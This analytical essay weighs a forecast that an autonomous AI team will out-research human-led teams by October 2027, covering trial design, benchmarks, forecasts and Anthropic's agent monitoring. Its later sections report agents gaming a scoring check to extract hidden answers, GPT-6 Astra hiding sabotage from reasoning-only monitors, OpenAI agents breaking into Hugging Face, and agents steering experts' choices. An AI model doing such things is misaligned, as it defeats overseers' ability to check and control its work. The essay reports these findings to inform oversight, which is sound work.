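Past grades suggest how strictly Benaich might read the 2027 prediction. The State of AI Report scorecard lists the prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard as a hit, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on one board for web development. It lists the prediction that agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" from hypothesis to paper as only a partial success, because several groups had reported discoveries but there was no broad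 agreement that they were significant. The leaderboard result was easy to measure, so a literal reading was enough, but the grade for the second prediction depended on what other people considered "meaningful". The 2027 prediction involves both measurement and opinion, since anyone can measure time and compute, but people can disagree about what counts as beating human researchers or setting an agenda.

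### Eight conditions in one sentence

| Part of the prediction | Loose reading | Strict reading | What a judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | People repair crashes and restart stalled agents | Nobody intervenes between the brief and the result | Which kinds of help to allow |
| AI team | One agent that starts its own helpers | Several agents that divide up the work | Whether failed copies count towards the budget |
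| Human-led opponents | Any published human result | Leading researchers with the best AI tools | Who competes, and with what tools |
| Model research | Any machine-learning task | Work that improves frontier models | How large and realistic the models must be |
| Equal time | The same number of calendar days | The same number of working hours | Whether agents may use nights and extra copies |
| Equal compute | The same processor time for experiments | The same total, including what the agents themselves use | What to charge for the agents' thinking |
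| Its own agenda | Agents choose the methods | Agents choose the problem | How much the brief may specify |
| Beats | One higher score | Repeated wins that hold up on larger models | How many wins, and who scores them |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had to intervene three times. The researchers repaired a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for clearer writing. A judge could ignore the repair because it added nothing to the research. The other two interventions are closer to supervision because they came after people had seen the drafts. A workable rule would allow repairs and automatic reminders to keep working, if the organisers write the reminders before the trial starts.

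Counting working hours instead of calendar days can reverse the verdict. In the weak-to-strong trial, the agents beat the human researchers in less time, five days against seven. But Wen and colleagues ran the agents for 800 hours in total, about seven times the 112 hours that two researchers would work in seven eight-hour days. The agents cost $18,000, close to the $16,800 that 112 hours of labour would cost at $150 an hour, the wage METR (2026) assumes for a junior AI researcher.

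Calendar time seems the better choice, because a lab wants to know how soon it will have a better model. The compute limit would then stop a lab from adding agents endlessly, but only if it covers the processors that run the agents as well as those that run the experiments. Otherwise, agents could also win by brute force by deliberating at enormous length before every experiment. Counting the agents' processors matters more when experiments are a smaller share of the cost. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most of METR's agent runs on a contest in fast training, but only about $100 of the $282 that an Opus 5.5 attempt cost in TasteVal.

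Benaich's term "human-led" allows the human team to use AI. AI already collaborates on most research at Anthropic, so a human team without it would be an unrealistic opponent. But if both teams have the same agents, the people could do as well as the AI team, on average, by letting their agents work alone. Losing would mean that human direction had made the research worse. That is possible, but it makes the test much harder for the AI team than competing against two people without agents. The harder test also fits Benaich's aim of testing research taste.

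A reasonable reading of "agenda" is that people can give the team a brief such as "make models of this kind better", but the team must decide which problem is worth working on. He can't mean only that the team chooses methods for a given problem, because Wen and colleagues' agents would then have come close to fulfilling the prediction before he made it. Requiring that the team get no direction at all would be too strict, since somebody has to tell the agents to do model research.

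### Why a mathematical proof would not count

AI has recently solved mathematical problems that professional researchers could not. Benaich cites Epoch AI's collection of open problems, which lists nine solutions, four by AI alone and five by people and AI together. The launch essay discusses these results under AI for science, separately from AI building AI.

It makes sense to separate solving open mathematical problems from model research, because model research aims to produce a better model and a proof doesn't change any model. Someone else has also already chosen the open problem, often long ago, so solving it shows little about a team's ability to choose research questions. The mathematicians who failed to solve it didn't have the same amount of time or computing power, so the comparison with them isn't on equal terms.

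Proving theorems also differs from model research. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a correct proof stays correct, whereas a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The same distinction applies to theoretical computer science. A proof that a calculation can be done faster would become part of model research if someone used it to train a better model with the same compute, but the evidence would then be the model rather than the proof.

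FrontierCS 2, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, is closer to model research because agents have to write working code. According to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026), the test deletes the code for the main contribution of each of 48 published computer science papers. The agent then has five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the published code on 28 of the 48 papers. But the papers cover computer science rather than model research in particular, and each came with a problem already identified as worth solving. The agent could also see all the surrounding code, which shows what the missing part has to do.

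### Why the size of the budget matters

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, an early attempt to compare agents and researchers directly. Agents and human experts attempt seven problems in machine-learning research engineering under time limits, and a program scores their solutions. The agents did better than the experts under short time limits and worse under long ones. METR points to the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents replicate published AI research.

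METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement is like a picker who can reach only some of the apples. It quickly finds those improvements and then gains little from further effort. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the second run finds mostly the same improvements. People start more slowly but can find more kinds of improvement.

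An organiser could therefore decide the winner by choosing the budget. To show how the result depends on budget, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each AI model started from a record set in March 2026 and had up to five days and $10,000, including processor time, to improve on it. METR then re-ran the solutions to remove lucky results.

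The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements after thousands of dollars of spending, and ended with real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour. On that estimate, people overtake GPT-5.5 at budgets of $2,300 and Opus 4.8 at $3,300. With $10,000, people would gain about 4%, well over twice what Opus 4.8 achieved.

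These results depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If 1% costs $10,000, the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and it would win the $10,000 contest. If 1% costs $1,000, people overtake it after $120 of spending. METR estimated the cost from what two prolific contributors remembered, supplemented by an AI judge's rough estimates of effort based on the submitted code. A trial that timed people as they worked would avoid this problem.

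People are much further ahead if only processor time counts. The two contributors said they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on processors for all their records. They set 25 records between them, and six of those alone add up to an improvement of 9.8%. An agent run spent most of its $10,000 on processors and gained at most 1.5%. METR thinks its set-up encouraged the agents to waste experiments, but doubts that fixing this would raise their best result by much.

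### Trials in 2026

The speedrun also has a track that counts training steps instead of seconds, and agents have taken the record there. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Code and Codex tried to improve the optimizer and related settings. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. The two agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, and the human contributors were not held to the same compute budget.

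By August, the claimed human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models, without internet access, from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the claimed human record. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The better models mostly did well by running experiments more carefully. They repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed.

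Fable 5 lost to the accumulated work of a community, so this comparison is as unfair to the agents as the May one was to the people. NanoGPT-Bench, a related test by the start-up Intology, is unfair in the same way. Prime Intellect reports that agents on that test recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress, but they had only about 2.7 days. Some of the human progress on such leaderboards also involved AI. In an April note, METR (2026) counted four speedrun records that credit both an AI agent and a human.

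The agents won by the widest margin in the weak-to-strong trial, but the two human researchers weren't free to invent new methods. They spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the agents started with that code. People also gave each of the nine agents a different research direction. When Wen and colleagues left the directions open, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made slower progress. The people who assigned the directions therefore set part of the agenda and deserve some of the credit for the result.

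Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing a whole research project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so it couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control personality traits in language models, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is becoming unreliable. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate allowance of processor time. The original papers' authors graded Claude's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

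The agents did all the engineering without trouble, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model-call budgets unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Equal budgets therefore do not ensure equal effort, and a trial should also test how well agents decide to use them.

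The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias could have lowered the scores, but it probably didn't change the outcome, because the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

The table compares these trials with the conditions. In each one, people chose the problem.

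| Trial | Is it model research? | Time and compute | What else people fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision (Wen and colleagues) | Yes, on small models | Agents: 5 days, 800 agent-hours; people: 7 days | The score and a direction for each agent | Agents won, 97% to 23% |
| Speedrun by steps, May (Prime Intellect) | Yes, on a small model | Agents: 2 weeks, 14,000 GPU-hours; people: no set limit | The target and which parts could change | Agents won, 2,930 steps to 2,990 |
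| Speedrun by steps, August (Prime Intellect) | Yes, on a small model | Fable 5: 8.7 days on eight H200s; people: no set limit | The target and which parts could change | People ahead, 2,600 steps to 2,726 |
| Speedrun by seconds (METR) | Yes, on a small model | Equal money, using an estimate of human cost | The target | Opus 4.8 ahead up to about $3,300, people beyond that |
| Two unpublished papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | Yes, in a broad sense | Agents: 6 days; people: months | The research question | Authors rejected both of the agents' papers |
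| Rediscovering a training technique (Owen and Bye) | Yes | Agents: thousands of dollars of processor time; people: no set limit | The kind of improvement and the score | Agents reached at most 15% of the human gain |
| FrontierCS 2 (Faisal) | Computer science in general | Agents: 5 hours; authors: no set limit | The missing part and the test | Opus 5.5 won 28 of 48 |

### A trial that could settle the question

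A fair trial could start by giving the AI team and the human researchers the same code for training a small language model and asking them to improve such models. Each team could work on the data, the network, the optimizer or reinforcement learning, and would have to decide for itself which was most promising.

Suppose each side gets 28 days and eight H100s. That is 5,376 GPU-hours, worth about $13,400 at $2.50 an hour. The human team has three experienced researchers, who work a total of 480 hours. Either side may use AI models, but every $2.50 it spends on model calls takes one GPU-hour from its budget. A team that spends $3,000 on calls gives up 1,200 GPU-hours, or 22% of its budget. This slightly overcharges for AI, since the price of a model call includes the developer's profit, but it stops either side from using AI models without limit.

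If one team improves the data and the other the optimizer, the judges can convert both results into compute. They train models with the original method on several budgets and measure how much compute it needs to match each new method. If a new method needs 100 GPU-hours to reach a result that took the original 150, the gain is a factor of 1.5. The final tests must stay hidden until both teams have submitted. When Wen and colleagues let their agents check scores without limit, the agents learned to extract correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

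Some good research, such as a method that makes a model easier to understand, may save no compute, so a trial that allowed such work would need a panel of experts to judge it. The judges shouldn't know which side produced which report, and one editor should rewrite all the reports in the same style, because agents' prose can reveal which reports they wrote. One of Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers called the agents' prose "dense and heavily hedged".

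Even blind judges make mistakes. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If a panel picked the better work three times out of four, an AI team that did better work in all five of its contests would be declared the winner of all five only 24% of the time. Measured gains are therefore better than judges' verdicts wherever the research allows them.

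One contest is weak evidence, because the AI team has a 50% chance of winning it if the two sides are equally good. Its chance of winning five out of five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But five contests are too few to detect a modest advantage reliably, as the last two columns of this table show.

| Paired contests | AI wins required | Chance if the sides are equal | Chance if AI wins 70% of contests in the long run | Chance if AI wins 90% in the long run |
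|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 59% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 26% | 81% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% | 99% |

Eight contests seem like a sensible minimum. An AI team with a large advantage would probably pass, but failing would not rule out a small advantage. The contests also have to be independent. If all eight used the same starting code, the AI team might win every time with the same trick, which should count as only one success. Each contest should therefore have a different starting model and a different human team, and the agents should keep no memory of earlier contests.

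The organisers should announce the trial and its rules in advance. If ten labs each ran five contests between equal sides, there would be a 27% chance that at least one lab's AI team would win all five by luck. If only that lab published, the public would see a convincing result without knowing about the other trials.

At the end of each contest, both teams would submit one method. The organisers would train it with eight new random seeds, then repeat the comparison with ten times as much compute per model. Prime Intellect used a similar rule for its records, which had to beat the target on average over eight runs by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The larger test should decide the contest. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on a production model, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

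Eight contests would cost about $215,000 in compute for the two sides and $576,000 in researchers' labour at METR's wage, not including retests. A leading lab could easily afford this, though it might struggle to spare 24 good researchers for a month. The contests would probably have to begin by July 2027 to leave time for retests and judging before Benaich grades the prediction that October.

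## How likely the prediction is to come true by October 2027

Benaich does not attach probabilities to his forecasts, so the closest substitute is his past hit rate. The State of AI Report's scorecard covers 69 graded forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. His hit rate is therefore 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half a hit.

The round graded in October 2026 had two hits, five partials and three misses. If each forecast had a 53% chance of being a hit, as the earlier record suggests, two or fewer hits in ten would happen about 4% of the time. But one such round in eight isn't very surprising, and with half credit for partials this one scores 45%, about the same as the 2018 forecasts.

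Forecasts about research have done slightly better, with 10 hits in 18. With so few forecasts, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The 2027 prediction's chances are lower than the roughly even odds this record implies, partly because of how the forecasts are graded.

### Who decides what counts as a hit

State of AI Report (2026) grades its own forecasts and publishes a one-line reason for each verdict. It grades a forecast as partial when the direction was right but a specific condition was not met, for example when a number approached a threshold without crossing it. The report advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

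Some of the hits are doubtful too. The State of AI Report 2021 predicted that small hybrid networks would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. The record was 90.88%, from a model with 2.44 billion parameters. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with 475 million, about a fifth as many, so it met neither condition. The authors still counted the prediction as a hit, though they wrote that MaxViT "almost matched" the record.

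The State of AI Report 2026 also says that its forecasts are never edited after publication. Yet its scorecard notes that the 2024 edition broadened a forecast that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, changing the wording to "acquires or builds". The report graded that forecast a hit, partly because cloud companies were designing their own chips.

The 2027 prediction leaves much more room for this kind of generous grading, since it has strict and loose readings and contains no number. The grading date could lower its grade, though. In October 2026, the State of AI Report graded its forecast about opposition to data centres only "partial" because the elections that opposition was supposed to influence were still a month away. If an AI team won a contest in September 2027 and outsiders were still checking the result when the report came out, the prediction might get the same grade.

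State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark for its record, because most of its forecasts concern unlikely events. One outside check suggests that its 2020 forecasts were not so unlikely. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 users of the forecasting site expected about four of the eight forecasts to come true, or about even odds on average. State of AI Report counted five, but that hit rate is little evidence of how well Benaich predicts less likely events.

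Readers can vote on the 2027 prediction on the scorecard page, but the page gives no totals.

### Three earlier forecasts about AI doing research

Benaich has made similar predictions before. In 2023 he predicted that self-improving agents would "crush" the best existing results in a complex environment, such as a big-budget video game or a scientific problem. The State of AI Report 2024 graded this prediction a miss.

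In 2024 he correctly predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that a paper by Sakana AI's system AI Scientist-v2 cleared the review threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading conference. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Including workshops made the prediction much easier to fulfill, since they accept many papers that the main conference would reject.

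The 2025 forecast was that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery, from hypothesis to paper. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* set out a demanding test before grading the forecast. People could set the broad field and provide access to equipment, but could not supply the central idea. An agent that improved its score on an existing benchmark would not count, because it had not chosen a scientific question.

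Even AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, fell just short of this standard. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method in that setting. But people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the answers and decided that the result mattered.

A record in the NanoGPT speedrun won't be enough if the same test applies to "setting its own agenda". The verdict on the 2025 forecast makes this less certain. That forecast was rated "partial" because of a question about whether the discoveries were significant, with no mention of who had chosen the research questions. One of the systems cited was Gemini Co-Scientist, although the earlier essay had classed Google's AI co-scientist as a helper in research that people lead.

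The 2027 prediction is harder than any of these three. None of them required the AI to beat human researchers who had the same time and compute, and the only one that came true needed only a workshop's approval. The State of AI Report 2026 also says that its missed predictions have usually been wrong about timing more than direction. For example, the 2023 forecast that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model was a miss, but it came true later. The 2027 prediction could fail in the same way if an AI team first wins a fair contest in 2028.

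### What outside forecasters expect

Other published forecasts about automated AI research are for different events. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028, but did not expect one in 2026. If the monthly chance were constant through 2027 and 2028, 60% by the end of 2028 would mean about 30% by early October 2027. If the monthly chance rises as models improve, which seems more likely, the October figure is lower.

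Clark's case rests mainly on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. PostTrainBench, which is closer to Benaich's contest, compares small open models fine-tuned by agents with the versions the models' developers released. In April the best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the developers' versions.

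Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas but, like Anthropic, thinks most progress doesn't depend on them. He expects a model could train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least below the frontier. Counted from May 2026, that means between May 2027 and May 2028, with Benaich's deadline near the middle. This part of Clark's forecast bears most directly on the prediction, though it doesn't require the AI to do the job better than people.

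The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, bases his argument on mathematics, where AI solved one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. There is little evidence that AI can ask deep mathematical questions, but it didn't need to in order to solve that problem. Patel thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research, because labs care whether a training recipe works, not whether anyone understands it.

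A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that somebody has to define a metric before an AI can improve it, and that defining good ones is most of the work. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good metrics already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study in which he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs do. Most of the improvement in public datasets came from filtering and from artificially generated text, both of which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

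Patel's reply works well for a contest judged by measuring the finished models. A team could choose between data and network design by trying both on a small scale, without deep theory. The reply works less well if "agenda" means deciding what kind of model is worth building, since there is no existing metric for that. His argument therefore supports the prediction more on a loose reading than on a strict one.

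Patel also mentions that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of agent use a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the agents these people directed cost nearly six times as much as they did. A human-led team in 2027 would probably work this way, so it would be much harder to beat than the two researchers in the weak-to-strong trial.

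Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, disagree about when AI research will be fully automated and what would follow. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo says full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

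They mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that loop to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. But an AI team could beat human researchers once without starting that loop, so Erdil's 20% doesn't mean that Benaich's prediction is unlikely.

Kokotajlo's record gives some reason to expect delays. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months. The comparison covers only 2025, so it misses most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

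The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more worried about the next year. He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Such a system could presumably outdo a team of AI researchers, so accepting his estimate implies at least a one in three chance that AI will have the necessary ability by late 2027.

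Experts surveyed in April and May gave much later dates, but for a far broader event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even the best AI researcher in the world would not qualify if it fell short in another occupation, such as law. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert's forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, or roughly 20% overall, and a median date of 2050.

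The panel has also underestimated AI before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

Forecasters don't always err in that direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but overestimated it on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 88% and the year's best result was 81%.

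OpenAI has set target dates rather than giving probabilities. It announced its automated research intern in September 2026, the month it had aimed for. Its target for an automated researcher is March 2028, five months after Benaich's deadline. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the first target, so the announcement shows only that its plans are roughly on schedule by its own standards.

The table compares these events with the 2027 prediction.

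| Forecast | What makes the event harder | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Clark: 60% or more by the end of 2028 | AI must be able to do all the work of building its successor | No human opponent or limit on compute; almost 15 more months |
| Patel: within a couple of years, possibly months | AI must match the best people across AI research | Nobody has to hold a contest |
| Kokotajlo: slightly over 50% in 2027 | AI research must need no people at all | No contest; nearly three more months |
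| Erdil: about 20% before 2029 | AI must surpass experts in every field | No contest; almost 15 more months |
| Forecasting Research Institute: median of 2050, if it happens | AI must be good at every mainly non-physical occupation | It needn't beat the very best people |
| OpenAI: automated researcher by March 2028 | It must be useful in the company's daily work | OpenAI judges the result; five more months |

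Nearly all of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Benaich's prediction also requires somebody to organise a fair comparison and report it in time, so it can fail even if the most optimistic forecasters are right about the technology.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the prediction comes true only if an AI team is good enough to win a fair trial while choosing its own direction, somebody holds that trial, and a convincing account of the win is public before the authors grade the forecast. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives the chance of all three, provided each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are illustrations and don't come from a survey or a fitted model.

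| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| An AI team is able to win | 25% | 65% |
| Somebody holds a fair trial in time | 15% | 50% |
| A convincing account is public in time | 50% | 90% |
| All three | about 2% | about 29% |

The range for ability is wide because the evidence conflicts. Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments more efficiently than experts when the goal is fixed, and leading models are improving quickly at this. But when Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a whole research question alone, it dropped its most ambitious ideas within hours. The human team would also have its own agents.

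The lack of a fair trial may be the bigger obstacle. People chose the problem in all seven of the 2026 comparisons between agents and people. A simple statistical rule gives a rough estimate of the chance that this will change. If something hasn't happened in n attempts, and all underlying rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it also won't happen in the next m attempts is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If there are seven more comparisons before the deadline, that chance is 8/15, which leaves about a 47% chance of at least one fair trial.

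This estimate is probably too high, because someone would have to organize a fair trial. The trial would take good researchers away from their work, and a lab with agents good enough to win might prefer to use them for research instead. The labs could also agree to slow down this kind of research before October 2027. On the other hand, a win would be excellent publicity, and several groups that build tests of AI research would like to run such a trial.

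If an AI team wins, the result is more likely than not to be published. But a lab would have good commercial reasons to announce the win and keep the method secret, just as Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence. Without details, outsiders couldn't check whether both sides had the same compute. This is a serious problem in the low case, while the high case assumes that an independent organiser publishes enough to settle the question.

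The midpoints of the three ranges give about 10%. That may be a little low, because the steps are related. If AI were far ahead of people, labs would be keener to demonstrate it, and even an imperfect trial would be persuasive. If there is a 20% chance of such a large lead, followed by a 70% chance of a trial and a 90% chance of publication, this case contributes about 13%. If there is also a 25% chance of a small lead, followed by a 20% chance of a trial and a 60% chance of publication, that adds 3%, for a total of about 16%.

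The authors may record a hit even if not all three conditions hold, so a recorded hit is more likely than the strict event. If the strict event has a 10% chance, and the authors would count a fifth of the remaining cases as hits, the chance of a recorded hit is 28%. A partial seems the most likely grade. The authors define a partial as a prediction that is right about the direction but fails one specific condition, which would be the case if agents beat people on equal terms at a problem that somebody else chose.

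News about a trial should change the estimate most. If nobody has announced one by July 2027, the chance of a fair trial in time might fall to 10%, which would lower even the high case to about 6%. If one were already under way, the estimate would range from roughly 12% to 58%, and most of the remaining uncertainty would be about whether the AI team could win.

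## How AI-led research is supervised and what limits have been proposed

Some of the human supervision that Benaich mentions comes from the engineer who assigns a job, corrects the agent and approves the result. Anthropic also runs automated monitors on its agents, regardless of who assigned the job.

Engineers alone would struggle to supervise agents at Anthropic's scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Wheatley explains that agents also hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so an engineer may approve a result without having seen most of the agents that produced it.

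### What the monitors check

The oversight figures come from the same September page as the 26% figure. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* lists three measures: coverage (the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor), review latency (how long a review takes) and the escalation rate (how often monitoring leads to an intervention). Checking actions before agents take them can prevent harm, but the checks have to be quick or the agents will spend their time waiting. A later review can take the whole job into account, though it is too late to prevent the action.

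Anthropic reported 100% monitoring coverage for August. The monitors blocked about 1 in 47,000 actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week, or one for every 600 agents on the busiest platform.

The share of review done by people depends on how many actions the agents take. If each of the 30,000 agents took one action a minute around the clock, they would take about 302 million a week. The monitors would block about 6,400 of these, and people would review one case for every 6 million actions. If each agent took one action every ten minutes, people would review one case for every 600,000. Software does nearly all of the monitoring on either assumption. The comparison is rough because a case may contain many actions, and it leaves out the engineers who check their own agents' work.

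Having people do only a small share of the review isn't necessarily a problem. Banks also screen card payments with software and have people check only the suspicious ones. The risk depends on how much the software misses, which neither the block rate nor the number of human reviews measures. A block rate of 1 in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitors rarely detect it.

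If people read more of the flagged cases, they still wouldn't find the harmful actions that were missed, because those weren't flagged. Checking a random sample wouldn't help much either. If 15 harmful actions got through among 302 million, a person who checked 10,000 at random would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding even one.

A better test is to stage known misbehaviour and count how often the monitors catch it. 박 says outside verification would require Anthropic to publish this detection rate and let a third party run its own tests. If the monitors caught 190 of 200 staged cases, the detection rate would be 95%, give or take about three percentage points. That rate would still cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought to stage.

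Whether monitoring catches sabotage also depends on what the monitors can see. Benaich describes OpenAI's sabotage tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at hiding harmful side tasks from monitors that read only its written reasoning. It almost never succeeded when the monitors could also see its actions. Benaich concludes that oversight has to follow what agents do.

### Whether people at level 4 really decide

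Monitors look for harmful actions, but an agent can also steer research by recommending one reasonable option over another. The engineer is supposed to make that choice, or at least notice it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tested whether experts make or notice such choices when working with an agent. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the experimenters had randomly assigned to favour one of the defensible options. The analysts went with the favoured option 86% of the time.

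With two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time, so 86% suggests that it influenced them a lot. The analysts didn't necessarily choose badly, since the options were defensible and deferring to a competent assistant on a close call can be sensible. But the study weakens the claim that people direct the work whenever they approve it. If 30,000 agents share a slight preference for one kind of experiment, a lab's research could drift toward it without anyone deciding that it should.

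Anthropic also wants its outside evaluators to verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with such evaluators. They would fill a gap, since evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET also warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

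### How much compute goes to safety research

Anthropic's third measurement is how compute is divided. In the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research used 6% of the compute that went to AI R&D. 박 reports that it used 12% of the compute that went to AI-led R&D.

Safety research used 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute but 12% of its AI-led R&D compute, so it was about twice as AI-led as R&D overall. If AI-led work used 30% of all R&D compute, for example, it would have used 60% of the compute for safety research. Much of the research meant to keep AI under control therefore already depends on AI, which makes it more important that the monitors work.

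It is much harder to say whether 6% is enough. One week may not be typical, particularly if a large training run was under way. Some safety research also needs little compute. The weak-to-strong trial cost about $18,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The share also depends on how safety research is defined, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps with both safety and sales. If another 6% of the compute went to such work, the safety share could be anything from 6% to 12%. An outsider could check the classification by repeating it on a random sample, but Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of this division.

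Anthropic also has a reason to measure compute that is largely unrelated to its own safety budget. Wheatley reports that the company calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI R&D and "a critical lever in a future pacing effort". Inspectors can count processors more easily than they can judge whether an idea is dangerous.

### Proposals to slow the research down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatures had grown to 1,386 by mid-September. The signers included Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

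The signers did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their best argument is that no single company or country can slow automated research alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. A lab gains by racing if its rivals slow down and loses by slowing down if they race, so each lab races even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. An agreement can change this only if the labs can tell when someone breaks it, which is why the signers asked first for tools to do that.

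A lab can pause some of its work on its own. OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Anthropic has also paused selected research. But Benaich notes that the pauses differed in scope and in their conditions for restarting, so they offer little guidance for a common rule.

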